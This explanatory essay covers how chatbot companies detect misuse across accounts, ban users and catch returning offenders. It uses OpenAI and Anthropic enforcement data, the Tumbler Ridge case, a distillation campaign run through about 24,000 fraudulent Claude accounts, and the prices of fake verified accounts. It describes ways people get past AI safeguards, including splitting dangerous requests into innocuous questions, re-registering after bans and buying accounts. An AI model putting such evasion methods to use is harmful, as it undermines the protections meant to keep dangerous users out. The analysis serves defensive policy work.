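A trusted access programme vets people before they get a capability. Account history shows what they did afterwards, but it is tied to the account rather than the person. Someone banned for misuse can open another account and look like any other new user, unless the company can link the two accounts.

### What a record adds to a single message

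Someone who asks how a school controls its side entrances might be a caretaker, a worried parent or a person planning an attack. A chat from the previous week might show which, though the wording of the question may not. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern arises, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

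In OpenAI's tests, these updates raised the rate of safe responses across several conversations by 52% for threats to other people and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI published no starting rates, so a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 91%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes about the user.

Repeated flags also help distinguish dangerous users from innocent ones. Suppose a filter flags one in 1,000 of an innocent user's chats and one in five of a dangerous user's, and each has 20 chats. If a single flag triggers a review, staff will review 2% of innocent users and 99% of dangerous ones. If a review requires three flags, staff will still review 79% of dangerous users but only about one in 900,000 innocent ones.

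That calculation assumes the filter's mistakes are independent, but for some people they aren't. A crime novelist or a security tester sets off the same filter for the same reason every week, and would quickly reach three flags. Account history is useful for separating accidents from habits, but it doesn't show whether someone has a good reason for the habit.

An account's history can also reveal when someone has split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, the decomposition attack Wybitul describes. So far it does this only partly. In May, OpenAI's work on safety summaries covered self-harm and violence, and the company said only that it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where splitting a request is most useful to an attacker.

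Sudden changes are harder to interpret. If an account that has produced lesson plans for two years starts asking for malware, its owner may have changed jobs, or someone may have stolen the password. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* reports that researchers found allegedly stolen logins for 20 million ChatGPT accounts circulating online. A thief who uses one benefits from the owner's good record. The sensible first response is to make the user log in again, because if the account was stolen, a ban would punish its owner.

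### From a warning to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, then pass suspicious accounts to trained reviewers. A reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation, which may lead to a call to the police. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings and limits on access among the milder penalties and says the company considers past and repeat violations when it chooses a penalty.

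Enforcement varies by offence. For people who seek child sexual abuse material, EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* describes a warning, a possible temporary suspension and, after repeated violations, permanent removal. For violence, OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company may pause the account if that happens several times.

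Anthropic also warns users before some bans. It bases warnings to businesses that use Claude through the API on the level of violations across the whole account, so a company that builds a tutoring app on Claude may get a warning because of a few of its customers. Anthropic bans people for repeated misuse, for breaking its terms of service, or for opening an account in a country it doesn't serve. Banned users can still log in to appeal, delete the account or export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

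Human review doesn't always make the system stricter or more accurate. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's software deactivated a man's account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons". The complaint says a member of the safety team decided the next day that the suspension was a mistake, although the chat logs named people he was targeting. His former girlfriend says he went on to use ChatGPT to harass her. A judge has since ordered that the account stay blocked.

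### Counting the bans

Anthropic publishes totals every six months. The columns below come from Anthropic (2025), Anthropic's report on late 2025 and Anthropic (2026).

| | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,500 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
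| Reversals as a share of appeals | 4% | 3% | 11% |

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, a period missing from the table (Anthropic, 2025). The total for early 2026 is nearly eight times the total for late 2025, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by reason. Growth in Claude's user base, better detection and a wave of fraudulent sign-ups could all have contributed to the increase.

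The rise in successful appeals suggests that mistakes may have become more common. At least 42,000 people lost accounts that Anthropic later decided they should have kept. If the people who didn't appeal had as good a case as those who did, the number of wrongful bans would be about 1.2 million. That estimate is almost certainly far too high, because people who run fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal, but the true number could be well above 42,000.

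The total number of bans also doesn't show how many people Anthropic shut out, because a banned user who opens a new account and loses that one too is counted twice. A very high number of bans can therefore be a sign that banned users are coming back.

OpenAI publishes much less on this. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, but no total for banned accounts. The company's EU report counts penalties, but OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that it records warnings as suspensions, so the suspension figures are a poor measure of how many Europeans lost access. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI's October announcement on violence also gave no number of bans or pauses.

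### Tumbler Ridge

The most serious known case of a chatbot ban that didn't hold involved the person who carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company's software flagged the person's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and that the company banned it after a reviewer examined it. According to the letter, OpenAI did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning.

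The banned user opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting users who return after a ban, but it missed the new account. The company discovered it only after the attacker's name became public.

People injured in the attack and relatives of victims dispute parts of this. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the chats a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but that the public relations team overruled them, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) describes another suit alleging that an OpenAI help article told people with deactivated accounts how to register again immediately. If that is right, OpenAI treated at least some bans as closing an account rather than excluding the person. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors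 among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that there were 37 private claims by September. By then British Columbia had also sued over the failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

OpenAI lowered its threshold for calling the police. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will consider a referral, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. OpenAI also promised to detect returning offenders better, and by April its published policy allowed it to extend a ban to a user's other accounts and take steps to stop new ones. Since July it has also told linked parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*).

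The change to referrals probably matters more. An effective ban would only have taken away the chatbot, whereas a referral might have led to a police visit. Nobody can know whether either would have prevented the attack. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the new thresholds "cold comfort" and argued that companies can't be trusted to set their own, according to CP24 (2026). He wants a national minimum standard for reporting.

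The rate at which OpenAI now recognises returning users would show whether the second change worked. OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with "relevant data", but hasn't committed to including that rate.

### Twenty-four thousand accounts

Tumbler Ridge involved one person and two accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a much larger case, in which three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They were doing distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers who run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

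Bans did little to stop these networks, because a new account replaced each one that Anthropic closed. Judging accounts one at a time didn't help much either. Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a keen programmer could reach in a few weeks, and the network mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Such requests became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same ability.

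Anthropic therefore looked for links between accounts. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent their requests in coordinated bursts. Anthropic then used IP addresses and request metadata to trace the requests to particular companies, and in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

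The evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models and hasn't released the underlying records. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three companies had responded. But OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security.

Anthropic responded partly by strengthening verification for universities, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters had most often exploited those routes to open accounts. Honest students and small firms now face more paperwork as a result.

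### What a check costs someone who wants many accounts

Any check at sign-up puts a price on a new account, but the company has to maintain the check to keep that price up. Researchers have measured the price by looking at what fake accounts sell for. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas and colleagues bought 4,695 Google accounts from underground sellers over ten months. Google asked for a phone number at registration to make bulk registration expensive, but sellers found cheap supplies of numbers, and the market price fell by 30% to 40%. It stopped falling only when Google began to penalise registrations from the phone carriers that sellers abused most.

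More recent prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025. In the year to July 2025, getting a fake account past a text-message check cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain. At those prices, 24,000 accounts would cost about $118,000 in Japan and $6,200 in the United States. Neither sum would deter a company training a model worth many millions. A person who wants a single replacement account would pay less than $5 on average in any of the three countries.

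Phone checks discourage spammers, who need thousands of accounts and earn little from each, but do little to stop a well-funded rival or one angry person. An ID check with a live selfie should cost more to defeat. It works best if the company also counts how many accounts use the same face or document, but that requires keeping some data from each check, which conflicts with New York's deletion rule for age data.

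### Real names in South Korea

South Korea went further than any chatbot company has in checking users' identities. From July 2007, large websites had to confirm the identity of anyone who wanted to post, normally by checking a name against a national registration number. The rule first applied to sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day and later to those with more than 100,000. Users could still post under a nickname, but the site could identify them.

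The government's own figures show that malicious comments fell only slightly, from 13.9% of the total before the law to 13.0% a year later. Cho, Kim and Acquisti (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, compared comments from before and after the law and found a larger effect, with swearing and similar behaviour down by as much as 30% overall. Most of the change came from people who commented once or twice, while the heaviest commenters carried on much as before. Neither comparison included a similar country without such a law, so other changes in those years could account for part of the difference.

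The law also gave websites a reason to hold identity records. In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of Nate, a portal, and Cyworld, a social network with the same owner. The country had about 50 million people. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in August 2012. It found that the law had not clearly reduced illegal posts, that some users had moved to foreign sites, and that the burden on speech and the risk of leaks outweighed the benefit.

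Casual offenders, who were the least committed to the abuse, held back when they knew the site could name them. Similar checks on a chatbot may be enough to deter a teenager who is curious about something nasty, but the people who worry chatbot companies most are more like the heavy commenters.

### Wikis that began to require accounts

Requiring people to open an account turns some of them away, even when they don't have to prove their identity. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis, websites that volunteers write together, that had let anyone edit and then suddenly required an account. They compared each wiki in the eight weeks before and after the change, adjusting for its existing trend.

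| Per week, in a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that someone later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that stayed | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| People editing for the first time with an account | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The rule eliminated most bad edits, as its supporters wanted. But the typical wiki lost about six good edits for every bad one it avoided, because good edits had been much more common. The number of new account holders rose on average, but it fell in 73 wikis and rose in 60. The wikis' administrators had chosen the rule, and there was no comparison group of similar wikis without it, so the estimates describe the immediate effect on communities of this kind.

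People who already had accounts also made about 37% fewer lasting edits, apparently because strangers' contributions, good and bad, had given them something to respond to. This loss shouldn't carry over to chatbots, whose users don't depend on each other in this way. Chatbot users also have more reason to sign up, since they want an answer for themselves rather than to help others. Still, if nearly everyone who meets a barrier is harmless, nearly everyone it puts off will be harmless too.

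### Evading a ban on Wikipedia and Reddit

Wikipedia has the best data on people who return after a ban. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) collected 8,551 pairs of accounts, each made up of a banned account and a later one by the same person. The new accounts resembled the old ones in their usernames, the pages they edited and the way they wrote. Given a returning user's account and an ordinary one at an early stage, software trained on such features would rate the returning user's as more suspicious about 85% of the time. Given an account known to belong to an evader, it nearly always ranked the correct banned account first.

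Accuracy of 85% is far too low for automatic bans, because returning offenders are a tiny minority of new users, but staff could use the predictions to decide which new accounts to check first. The study can't show how many banned people come back, since it includes only those Wikipedia caught and would miss anyone who changed their habits completely.

A ban can be useful even if some people evade it. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) tracked the former members of two hateful forums that Reddit closed in 2015. More of them left Reddit than expected, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. But Reddit had closed forums rather than individual accounts, so members lost an audience that a new username couldn't restore. A banned ChatGPT user who opens a new account loses saved chats but gets the same chatbot back.

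### Nobody else is in the room

Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts are also public, so thousands of volunteers help find vandals and recognise those who return. A private chat has only one human participant, who won't report their own misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports from outsiders, but an outsider usually learns of a problem only when a scam message or a threat arrives.

Detection therefore depends almost entirely on the company's own software and staff, and outsiders can't check what they miss. The second Tumbler Ridge account, for example, was discovered only because police and journalists had identified the attacker by other means.

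The companies know more about their users than a Wikipedia volunteer does, because they can compare payment cards, devices, internet addresses and the full text of every chat. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had banned a network of fraudsters in Cambodia and blocked their new registrations, which requires such comparisons. For as long as it wants the bans to last, the company has to compare every new user with the people it has banned.

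### People with no record

If a long, clean record earns trust, newcomers start at an unfair disadvantage. A new user may be a returning offender, but is far more likely to be a student, a pensioner or someone who has changed email address. Treating all new accounts as suspect would repeat the wikis' mistake on a larger scale. It would also be hardest on people who avoid long records to protect their privacy.

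A waiting period for a few dangerous functions is easier to defend. Suppose a company catches and bans a misuser ten days after he starts misusing each account, and he immediately opens another. Without a waiting period, he never loses access. If the function opens only after 30 days of normal use, he can use it for ten days out of every 40, while an honest newcomer waits only once.

A patient attacker can get around a waiting period by opening several accounts in advance, or by buying old or stolen ones with good records. Waiting is therefore a reasonable defence against impulsive people but does little to stop organised groups, which are better identified by links between their accounts. Newcomers who can't wait, such as a security analyst in the middle of an incident, could be vetted through a trusted access programme instead. All other uses, such as help with algebra or tax forms, can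 stay open to new accounts from the first day.
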